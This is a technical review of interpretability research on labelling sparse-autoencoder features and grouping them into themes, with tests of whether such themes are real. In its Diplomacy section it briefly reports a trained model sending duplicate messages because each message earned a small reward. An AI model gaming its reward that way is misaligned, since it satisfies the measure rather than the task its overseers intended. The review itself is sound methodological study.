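McCann's alternative, which needs no new judgements, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that have that label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall below 0.01. But adding a meaningless word to each label would avoid the penalty.

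### How typical the 722 features are

The 82.1% figure probably doesn't apply to a whole dictionary, because Marks and colleagues looked for features that help a model match a verb to its subject. They used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", estimated how much each feature affected the model's preference for "is" or "are", and kept the features with the largest effects. Such a search is bound to find many features for singular and plural.

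Their paper describes these circuits for Pythia-70M, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) mentions similar ones for Gemma 2 2B. The labels fit this explanation, since 13 of the 15 most common concern singular or plural. Those 13 cover 307 features, 43% of the total. Most of the other features that Marks and colleagues examined by hand came from a classifier of professions, which explains the labels "she" and "he".

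Many of the collisions are between features of different dictionaries, because each site has its own dictionary. A researcher who works with one dictionary would never group those features. But collisions must occur within dictionaries too, because the 101 features for plural nouns average more than five per site, and all ten features labelled "she" come from a single site.

People wrote these labels, which average three words. McCann expects collisions to be more common among machine-written labels, because explainers have less evidence and are meant to produce labels with high detection scores. But exact repeats could be rarer, because explainers often write longer labels and vary the wording. For machine-written labels, comparing meanings is therefore a better test than looking for exact repeats.

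### When a shared label does harm

Shared labels may not seem like a problem when the aim is to find themes. A theme about apologies should contain several features about apologies, and labels specific enough to tell those features apart might hide what they have in common.

Marks and colleagues used a group of features without needing to know how similar ones, such as two features for "she", differed. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to rely on gender. They read the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, and turned those off. Many of the 67 responded to gendered pronouns or names. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

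But this worked because all the features in the group were irrelevant to the task. If features with the same label change in opposite directions, the total for the theme can be misleading. Suppose the apology theme contains only features A and B, which are never active in the same reply. The table gives the number of replies, out of 1,000, in which each is active.

| | Old version | New version |
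|---|---|---|
| Feature A: apologies for the company's mistakes | 100 | 50 |
| Feature B: sympathy with the customer | 50 | 350 |
| Either feature | 150 | 400 |

The new chatbot apologises for the company's mistakes half as often as the old one and expresses sympathy seven times as often. The researcher would report that it apologises more, because the count rose from 150 to 400.

Counting features instead of replies can count the same change more than once. If six of the ten features that changed most have labels about apologies, apology looks like the main difference between the versions, even if all six are active on the same replies and so reflect one change.

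Label collisions do the most harm to claims about mechanism. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M predicts the verb form after "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause that follows. Attention moves the subject's number to the end of that clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. Saying that the model "uses a plural-noun feature" to predict the verb form doesn't identify the feature's layer or the step it is involved in. McCann suggests reading such a statement as a claim about one of the many features with that label.

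### A test of machine-written labels

In *SAEExplainer*, He and colleagues tested whether features that are far apart get machine-written labels that are too similar. They took 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compared every pair by the cosine similarity of the decoder directions and by the cosine similarity of the labels' text embeddings. They then counted how many of the tenth of pairs with the least similar directions were also in the tenth with the most similar labels.

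| Labels | Share of distant pairs with very similar labels |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Neuronpedia | 6.7% |
| *SAEExplainer* | 3.7% |

If labels were unrelated to decoder directions, the share would be about 10%, and the default labels did worse than that. Each group contains a tenth of all pairs, so the figures also apply in reverse. Of the pairs with the most similar default labels, 15.9% were among those with the least similar directions.

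One possible reason is that the lowest cosine similarities are usually negative, and features that point in partly opposite directions may still concern the same subject. But all three rows used the same features, so the difference between 15.9% and 6.7% must come from the labels. The default labels are often vague. For example, two features with distant directions were labeled "technical terms related to web development and design" and "technical terms related to databases and software development". *SAEExplainer* described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

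*SAEExplainer*'s lead over Claude is less impressive than it looks, because *SAEExplainer* writes each label from the feature's decoder direction, and the test compares labels with decoder directions. The test also uses a looser standard of similarity than most grouping does. It counts a tenth of all pairs as "very similar", so in a set of 2,000 features each feature has about 200 such partners on average, whereas a theme may contain only ten features. Almost identical labels might indicate similar directions more reliably than these figures suggest.

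### Related features with different labels

The opposite error is to separate features that belong together. This can happen because there are several ways to describe a feature. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "Gu followed by letters or syllables", while the model that Meng and colleagues trained produced "gu- prefix". A good text embedding should place those two labels close together, but it may not help when labels describe different aspects of a feature. Marks and colleagues noticed that their annotators often described a feature by its subject, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. If one annotator noticed the subject and another noticed the grammar, two nearly identical features would end up in different themes.

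He et al. give an example of two features with similar directions, one active on "has" and the other on forms of "have". Neuronpedia labels the first "phrases indicating possession or ownership" and the second "instances of the word 'have' in various forms and contexts". Going by these labels, a researcher could easily put the first under property and the second under grammar.

Training can also split one subject among several features. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several specific features in place of one general feature in a smaller dictionary. A general apology feature might split into one for apologies about late parcels and one for apologies about billing errors. An explainer could label these "late deliveries" and "incorrect charges", and the researcher would have a delivery theme and a money theme but no apology theme.

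Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that begin with L that is inactive on "lion", which has its own feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages the autoencoder to combine two concepts in one feature. Suppose the activation on "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one representing the initial L and the other representing lions. If each vector has its own feature, both features have a strength of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature that points along the sum can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which lowers the penalty by almost a third.

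The decoder directions of the resulting "lion" feature and the L feature have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so the two features are clearly related. But their labels would be something like "lions" and "words beginning with L", and they are never active on the same token, so a researcher comparing labels or activations would not group them.

More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

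### Different features from another training run

The features available for grouping also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

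Ghosh and colleagues used nearly the same rule to compare dictionaries trained on different amounts of data.

| Model | Dictionaries compared | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Two random starts, about 33,000 features | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | Two random starts, about 131,000 features | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU design | 50 million and 500 million tokens | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK design | 50 million and 500 million tokens | 29% |

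With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no close match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched features had good labels. One was labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The closest feature in another dictionary was labelled as characters inside longer, often non-English words. A high detection score therefore doesn't show that another training run would produce the same feature.

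Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This doesn't contradict the lower figures, which are shares of features above a similarity threshold rather than averages. They also used smaller dictionaries on a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features. Average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent group of features and 0.51 for the rarest.

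Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that most unstable features are rare and respond to surface forms, and that each contributes little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Themes about content may therefore change less between runs than the table suggests. They also found that unstable features lie in regions of activation space that recur across runs. If two arrows at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees within their plane, they still span that plane, although neither matches an original arrow. Similarly, two dictionaries might divide the subject of apologies differently and still cover it equally well.

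### Four kinds of likeness

Two features can have similar labels or decoder directions, activate on similar text, or affect the model's output in similar ways, and these kinds of similarity support different claims.

| Likeness | How to measure it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Similarity of the labels' text embeddings, or a language model's rating | The descriptions are about the same thing |
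| Decoder direction | Cosine similarity of the two directions | The features change the rebuilt activation in nearly the same way |
| Co-activation | Jaccard index of the texts that activate each feature | The features occur in the same texts |
| Effect on output | Similarity of the changes when a researcher turns up each feature | The features make the model write about similar things |

The best evidence is on the relationship between label wording and decoder direction. Song and colleagues used a language model to label features matched across two training runs, then used a GPT model to rate the similarity of each pair of labels from 1 to 10. The GPT model rated 20 pairs in each range of cosine similarity.

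| Cosine similarity | Pairs in this range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Features with very similar directions usually had similar labels, but moderate similarity between directions was a poor guide to whether the labels would be similar. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of two features with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where one label is about medical topics such as cancer and the other is about mathematical expressions and code.

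Features with similar labels can still have very different directions, because a dictionary has far more distant pairs of features than close ones. Suppose a feature has five close neighbours, four of which have a label similar to its own, and 10,000 distant features, of which only 0.5% do. Then 54 features have similar labels, but only four of them are close in direction.

Less is known about co-activation. McCann assumes that features with the same label tend to be active on the same text, since an expert would otherwise have labelled them differently, but doesn't measure this. Co-activation depends on the unit of text. A feature for "sorry" and a feature for "forgive" would never be active on the same word, but they might often be active in the same reply. Co-activation can also come from the study corpus. If most of the chatbot's apologies concern late parcels, for example, features for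 apologies and parcels may often be active in the same reply.

A feature's effect on the output can differ from all of these. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, added a feature's decoder direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B while the model wrote short texts. They then ran the texts back through the model and recorded how the average activation of every feature had changed:

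$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[f(x)]$$

One feature was active on the names of months, but only when they followed a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Turning it up made the model write the digits of years. A researcher who sorted features by label would group it with other features for months, although by its effect it belongs with features for years.

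Chalnev and colleagues also used these effects to look for wedding-related features in an older Gemma model. Starting from one wedding feature, they searched for features with similar effects, and separately for features with similar decoder directions. Both searches found the features for wedding, marriage, wife, husband and relationship. The search by direction also found parents and siblings, while the search by effect instead found 11 others, including ceremony, bride and groom, venue, party and photography.

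This is a single example, and the researchers grouped the features by eye. They could have left out a feature that had a similar effect but a label that seemed irrelevant, so the comparison may understate how much effects and labels differ. Even so, someone sorting by label could easily have put "photography" with the arts and "venue" with buildings, and missed their connection to weddings.

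## Grouping features into themes and testing the groups

A theme may be an arbitrary group of features even if their labels are accurate. Whether it matches anything real depends on how the researcher formed the group, and the strength of the evidence depends on what they compared it with.

### Sorting labels

The simplest method is to have a language model sort a list of labels into groups. Yan and colleagues asked one for four to eight clusters in their study of a model learning to play Diplomacy. Each cluster needed a name of two to five words, a description of three to five sentences with specific words in quotation marks, and a list of its features. Features that became more active during training could not share a cluster with features that became less active. The prompt's sample answer is a cluster called "Alliance-Building Language", which combines possessives such as "our", verbs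 such as "coordinate" and phrases such as "let's agree".

A model that follows this prompt will return at least four named clusters for any list of labels, even a random one, so tidy clusters are not evidence that the features belong together.

Jiang and colleagues give the language model some text as well as the labels. To compare two sets of documents, they select up to 200 features whose frequency differs most between the sets and write new labels for them. A language model then merges these features into at most ten hypotheses. For each feature, it receives the label, one text that activates the feature and one that doesn't, with instructions to ignore the feature if its label does not fit the marked words. The model may therefore catch a bad label, although one example of each kind is very little evidence.

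They also formed groups from a key phrase. For "step by step reasoning", for example, they kept the 500 features whose labels had the most similar text embeddings. This is a good way to pursue a specific question, but it always returns 500 features, even for a subject the dictionary doesn't cover.

### Grouping by activity

Researchers can also group features first and name the groups afterwards. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* to predict what a model would learn from preference data. Such data contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, and in each pair raters or another model chose one answer and rejected the other. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones.

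Features that tend to be active on the same answers were put into one cluster, and GPT-5 mini then described each cluster from random examples. Because the clusters were formed before they were described, a bad description can mislead a reader about a cluster but can't change which features are in it.

For each pair of answers, they scored each cluster by how many of its features were active on the chosen answer, minus how many were active on the rejected one, divided by the size of the cluster. If three of four features are active only on the chosen answer and the fourth only on the rejected one, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. They also sorted the pairs of answers into groups by subject. For a subject group $B$ and a cluster with score $u_i$ on pair $i$, they computed

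$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_i]$$

The second term is a baseline. Suppose a cluster about apologies averages 0.30 on questions about late parcels and 0.10 on everything else. The 0.10 may only mean that chosen answers are longer and so activate more features. Subtracting it leaves a difference of 0.20 that is specific to late parcels. The researchers kept a result only if $\Delta$ had the same sign in two separate halves of the data. This check is lenient, because pure noise would pass it half the time.

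The main test was to train Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compare its answers before and after training. Across clusters, the predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variance in the actual ones. A second version, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the model had little to learn from. One prediction was that safety refusals would change, and the trained model scored lower on a test of refusals.

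This is good evidence that the clusters capture something training acts on, but not that their names are accurate, because the calculation didn't use the names. The 90% figure would be more informative if compared with the same figure for random clusters, since the average over any set of features might be fairly predictable.

Groups based on shared activity depend on the corpus. Jiang and colleagues found that features for biographies often occurred with features for lists of categories in the Pile, because it includes many Wikipedia articles, which have both. A researcher could reasonably label this group "Wikipedia articles", but the group would not be evidence that the model treats biographies and categories as one subject.

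### Grouping by the contexts that activate a feature

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* presents a method for features from different layers, whose decoder directions are hard to compare. It represents each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by the strength of the activation. Each token is a point in a space that combines the model's activations at every layer, including those closest to the output. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the least work needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other:

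$$D(i, j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from point $z_p$ to point $z_q$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of weight between them. Suppose one feature has half its weight on apologies for late parcels and half on apologies for billing errors, while another has all its weight on apologies for late parcels. If the cost between the two kinds of apology is 4, the distance between the features is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, because half the weight has to move.

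The paper tests the method on circuits, which are networks of features that together produce a particular output. Each method sorted a circuit's features into groups. A language model then read half the members of a group, wrote a caption, and had to pick out the other members from a mixture that included features from other groups. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Basis for grouping | 50 features, Gemma 2 2B | 50 features, GPT-2 | 200 features, Gemma 2 2B | 200 features, GPT-2 |
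|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Decoder directions, cosine similarity | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions, Euclidean distance | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Language model sorts the features | 0.58 | 0.65 | not run | not run |

Grouping features by context was the best method, or about as good as the best, in every case, but a language model came close on the smaller circuits. It could not sort the features in the larger circuits because the list was too long for its context window. The comparison has no random groups, so it is hard to tell how far 0.60 is above chance. The comparison may also favour grouping by context, because the language model's caption depends on the text that activates the features.

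### The Diplomacy study

Yan and colleagues provide the most direct test of themes formed from labels. They trained a large Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. A model learning the game therefore produces a lot of text. The two training runs, of 25 steps each, cost about $30,000 in total and produced 6,400 game records. Performance improved in one run and stalled in the other. Their main analysis used 900 records from the successful run, 36 from each step.

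They ran the records through Gemma 3 27B and measured its features on the player's output, leaving out the rules and the other players' messages. For each game, they recorded whether each feature was active and its maximum, mean and total activation. They then used two kinds of correlation to test how closely each of these four measures followed the training step.

A language model labelled the features that had the strongest correlations and rated each from 1 to 5 on three scales. Two scales measured how consistent the active tokens and their contexts were, and the third measured how interesting the feature was. A feature that revealed a bug, a failure or an important learned behaviour could get a 5 for interest, while generic language patterns got a 2 and formatting or punctuation got a 1. Features that scored below 3 for interest were left out of the sorting prompt, so a feature labelled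 as punctuation had almost no chance of joining a theme, whatever it actually responded to.

The filter does not seem to explain the results. In the later test with language-model judges, the groups did about as well without the filter as with it. Single features improved when the researchers applied the filter to them, but they still did worse than the groups.

A separate method, used for comparison, worked from summaries instead of features. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the games and then each training step, and Claude Opus 4.5 read the summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how play had changed.

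Three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring and whether it was easy to apply to new examples. A test then measured whether a hypothesis helped language models tell early play from late play.

| Source of hypotheses | Worth exploring | Easy to apply | Helped the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
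| Groups of features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The experts liked the summaries best, even though the summaries helped the judges least. Groups scored higher than single features on every measure. The most helpful group, about the model correcting itself mid-thought, raised the judges' accuracy by 53 percentage points, and the Napoleon theme raised it by 47.

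### What the judges' test measures

Each judge read two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and had to identify which came first. It did this once without the hypothesis and once with it. If the hypothesis was that a behaviour had increased, the late passage came from text on which the features were active, and the early passage was chosen at random.

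This choice of passages lets a false hypothesis pass. Suppose 10% of passages mention fleets at every stage of training, and the hypothesis is that mentions of fleets increased. Every late passage in the test would mention fleets, but only 10% of the early ones would. A judge who followed the hypothesis would be right in the 90% of pairs where only the late passage mentions fleets, and guessing in the rest would bring the accuracy to 95%.

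The 90% result is therefore mainly evidence that a judge can use a group's description to recognise text that activates the group's features. The evidence that the behaviours increased comes from the correlations with training step.

Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both passages at random. The average gain in accuracy stayed at 8.3 points for summaries and fell from 8.0 to 7.0 points for features. This suggests that the choice of passages did not inflate the average gain much, but the paper reports no separate figure for groups.

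Some of the groups' advantage may also come from their longer descriptions, which quote specific words. The summaries are at a disadvantage on short passages because a hypothesis about alliances over a whole game is hard to apply to 250 tokens. The three single features shown in the results table raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points, but none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which is hard to reconcile with a count of nine significant features.

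The study's best evidence for particular themes comes from counting words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 20 to 50 keywords for each feature, and the researchers counted them in the player's messages and diary. For the features in the Napoleon theme, the counts rose along with the activations. Another pair of features suggested that the player had started sending duplicate messages and writing duplicate diary entries. The duplicate messages made sense because each message earned a small reward, but the diary entries earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors, so this finding, like the keyword counts, doesn't depend on trusting the labels.

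### Whether themes help people

In a second user study, 32 volunteers did much the same task as the judges. Each saw up to five pairs of passages without a hypothesis and then the same pairs with one. Accuracy without a hypothesis was about 48%, close to chance. The table gives some of the results.

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to territory ("my territory", "your domain") | Group | 100% | +52 |
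| More hostility to Germany | Summary | 89% | +41 |
| Imperial role-play | Group | 83% | +35 |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | Group | 33% | −15 |
| Diplomacy in foreign languages | Group | 20% | −28 |
| Fewer problems with tools | Summary | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 groups and one of the six summary hypotheses made people more accurate. The others made people less accurate, including some hypotheses that sound sensible. Some passages for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language, so readers could not apply it and may have looked for meaning in other differences.

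The individual figures are rough because the 18 hypotheses had only 277 responses, about 15 each, and roughly half of those were answers without the hypothesis. Someone guessing on eight pairs would get at least six right 14% of the time. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single row, and it shows that people's opinion of a hypothesis is a poor guide to its usefulness.

In another test, the researchers added descriptions and examples of ten behaviours to the prompt of an untrained model playing France. Its average score over ten games was 43.65, compared with 38.20 over ten games without the additions. The paper reports a *t* statistic of 2.91 and *p* = 0.006, but those values match twenty games in each condition. With ten in each and the same standard deviations, *t* would be about 2.06 and *p* just above 0.05. Two of the ten behaviours, hostility to Germany and calculated risk-taking,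 also closely match hypotheses from the summaries. For these reasons, and because any ten sensible tips might have helped, the test is weak evidence for the groups in particular.

The biggest limitation is that all the themes come from one successful run in one game. Persona play in particular could be due to chance, and a second run might have produced a different persona or none.

### Key phrases and document clusters

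Jiang and colleagues used groups of features to sort documents. They clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems by which features were active, using only the 500 features from their search for "step by step reasoning". For comparison, they also clustered the solutions by ordinary text embeddings.

To test the clusters, a language model assigned each solution to one of them based only on the cluster descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned back to it.

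| Method | Cluster | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selected features | Procedures with words such as "First" and "Then" | 0.75 |
| | Explanations with words such as "so" and "since" | 0.55 |
| | Direct statements and calculations | 0.73 |
| Text embeddings | Time, distance and speed | 0.42 |
| | Costs, purchases and change | 0.94 |
| | Counting objects | 0.98 |

Clustering by features grouped solutions by how they were written, whereas clustering by embeddings grouped them by the subject of the problem. An embedding model instructed to focus on reasoning style still grouped them by subject. In the embedding space, the feature-based clusters were only slightly tighter than a random sample of solutions, so the embeddings would probably not have revealed them.

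The clusters seem real, but the name "reasoning" may overstate what they capture. Two are recognisable from a few connecting words, and a writer can make the same argument with "then" or "so". "Styles of explanation" would be a safer description.

Their comparisons of chatbots include a more direct check on themes. After a language model had merged the features into hypotheses, a second model read every response and judged whether it had the proposed property. By this measure, the share of responses that invited further interaction was 46 percentage points higher for Grok 4 than for other leading models, and the share that clarified ambiguities was 20 points higher. These figures don't depend on whether the features were active in the right places. A feature with a poor label could still lead the researchers to a true difference, and a false theme would probably fail this check.

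They also tested whether the method could find known differences, using film descriptions from different genres and chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. GPT-5 scored the top five features against the true difference, giving 1 for the same property, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average scores were 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. For musicals, however, the feature with the largest difference had a label about constructing a creative scenario, which would have made a misleading theme.

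### Sorting features into fixed classes

A researcher can also choose the themes before reading any labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) sorted features of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into five classes. GPT-4 chose a class for each feature after reading 20 tokens that strongly activated the feature, with a few words of context. Semantic features respond to a shared meaning, syntactic features to a grammatical role, and lexical features to the form of a word. Prediction features vary with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the fifth class is for all other features.

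Two graduate students checked 500 features from each layer, 100 from each class. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its table for layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, which compares GPT-4's choices with human ones, is less favourable:

| GPT-4's class | Share that people put in the same class |
|---|---|
| Semantic | 82% |
| Syntactic | 86% |
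| Lexical | 84% |
| Prediction | 79% |
| Other | 62% |

The average is 78.6%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.73. The higher figure may be the agreement between the two students. Either value is respectable for such broad classes. Claude 3 Opus classified 200 of the features and agreed with GPT-4 at a kappa of 0.84. But all these raters used the same kind of evidence, so they could agree on the wrong class for a feature whose strongest examples are misleading.

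Another test used brain scans recorded while eight people listened to 27 stories. Guo and colleagues ran the same stories through GPT-2 XL and used the features to predict activity in the brain's language areas. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity on stories left out of the fitting.

| Features used | Correlation on unseen stories |
|---|---|
| All | 0.304 |
| Semantic | 0.285 |
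| Random, with the same total variance | 0.213 |
| Random, the same number | 0.198 |
| Syntactic | 0.127 |
| Lexical | 0.019 |

A group of semantic features did much better than random groups, and the outcome did not depend on anyone's opinion of the labels. To test how much classification errors would matter, the researchers randomly moved 5%, 10% and 20% of features to other classes. The semantic features' unique contribution to the predictions fell from 0.048 to 0.044, 0.041 and 0.035 respectively, but remained the largest. Real errors may do more harm than random ones if they all go in the same direction, for example if GPT-4 tends to call word-driven features semantic.

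They then divided the semantic features into five finer themes, such as emotion and space. From earlier brain research, they predicted that ten of the 25 possible links between a theme and a brain region would appear. Seven links were statistically significant, six of them predicted. If seven links were picked at random, the probability of including at least six predicted ones would be 0.7%. Themes chosen in advance are much more convincing here than themes named after looking at the results, because a researcher can usually think of a reason for any link.

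### Base rates

The simplest test of a theme is to ask how many features it would have contained by chance. Suppose a researcher selects 200 features whose activity differs between two chatbots, and 12 of them have labels about computer code. That looks like a theme. But if 5% of the labels in the dictionary are about code, a random selection of 200 would include ten on average:

$$200 \times 0.05 = 10, \qquad \sqrt{200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 3.1$$

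The second number is the standard deviation, so 12 is well within the normal range. A random selection would contain at least 12 such features about 30% of the time. It would contain 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so 20 would be good evidence that code labels are overrepresented.

The comparison should include only features that the researcher could have selected. If only half the dictionary is active on the chatbots' replies, and 8% of that half has code labels, the expected number of code features is 16, and the selection contains fewer than that. The number of themes also matters, because a researcher who checks 30 unrelated themes at the 5% level should expect one or two to pass by chance.

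In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained a classifier to predict from a model's features whether it needed to use an external tool, such as a search for market data. Four of the top five features for the model GPT-OSS had labels about numbers or measurements, and the fifth was about legal and formal language. The paper describes these as numerical and formal-language features associated with tool decisions, but its main results don't include a base rate, meaning the share of all available features with such labels. If 10% of the available features have labels about numbers, a random selection of five would include at least four of them about once in 2,000 tries. If 30% do, it would happen about once in 30. The formal-language theme barely counts as a theme because it rests on a single feature.

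### Shuffled labels and a second explainer

Another test is to shuffle the labels among the selected features and group the features again. A language model that sorts only labels receives the same list before and after the shuffle, so it should produce much the same themes, with the labels now attached to different features. The researcher therefore has to compare something that doesn't depend on labels, such as how often features in the same theme are active on the same replies.

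For example, the average overlap between features in the chatbot's apology theme might be 0.30. The researcher could shuffle the labels 1,000 times and calculate the overlap for the new apology theme each time. If only four shuffles reached 0.30, the original theme would be more closely connected than a random group of the same size. If 400 did, there would be little evidence that the labels group features that are active together.

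To check the names, the researcher could give the language model 200 random labels from the dictionary. If it again returns themes called "Apology" and "Money", those names may reflect the dictionary or the language model more than the chatbots.

Labeling the features again with a second explainer tests whether the themes depend on one model's wording. In the chatbot example, the original themes contain three, four and three features, which makes 12 pairs of features that share a theme. Suppose the second explainer labels the refund feature "apologies for a wrong charge", and the feature moves from the money theme to the apology theme. This separates three of the 12 pairs, so 75% stay together. Random groups with the new sizes would keep 27% together on average. The themes are therefore fairly stable, but the refund feature needs a closer look.

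### Prediction on unseen text

A theme that describes a real difference should also appear in text that was not used to form it. The researcher can select features and form themes on half the replies, then count the themes in the other half. This guards against differences that arose by chance in the sample. It does not test whether the themes are named correctly, because a misnamed group can be just as predictive.

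Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed both parts to some extent. They built a classifier to detect AI-written text, using only features whose labels scored above 0.7 in a test on other documents. They then tested it on text from outside the training collection. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, for two such test sets.

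| Sparse autoencoders | Features allowed | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public ones | All | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| | Well-labelled only | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| Adapted to the training texts | All | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| | Well-labelled only | 95.3 | 94.5 |

Restricting the classifier to well-labelled features lowered its score by less than one point with the adapted autoencoders. With the public ones, it lowered the score by six points on one test set, so some of the useful features did not have good labels. A researcher who formed themes only from well-labelled features would have missed them. Whether a label passes the threshold also depends on a single score from 50 documents, and such scores can change considerably with new examples.

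### Which of these tests the studies ran

The table compares the five studies that formed groups, according to their main results.

| Study | Comparison with random groups | Second explainer or labeller | Unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | No | No | No, the passages came from the same training run |
| Jiang and colleagues | Only for clusters of documents | No, they relabelled features but did not compare the groups | No, the judge read the responses used to form the themes |
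| Guo and colleagues | Yes, matched for number and for variance | Yes, for 200 features | Yes, new stories |
| Bhalla and colleagues | No | No | Yes, new answers after training |
| *Semantic Optimal Transport* | No, only with other ways of grouping | No | No, but it held back half the members of each group |

None of these studies compared a theme's share of the labels among the selected features with its share in the whole dictionary, and none regrouped features after fully shuffling the labels. The random reassignment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to a shuffle. This is surprising because both tests take little work. Computing the base rate only requires counting existing labels, and a shuffle needs no new labels or model runs if the researcher has stored the activations.

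A claim about a text can be tested even more directly, as Yan and colleagues did when they searched for duplicate messages. The researcher in the chatbot example could draw 100 new replies from each version, hide which version wrote them, and have someone mark the ones that apologise. If that person finds 16 apologies from the old version and 41 from the new one, the new version does apologise more, regardless of how good the labels or groups were. If they find 30 and 31, the apology theme is wrong, and the researcher can reread the replies that activated the theme's features to find out what increased instead.
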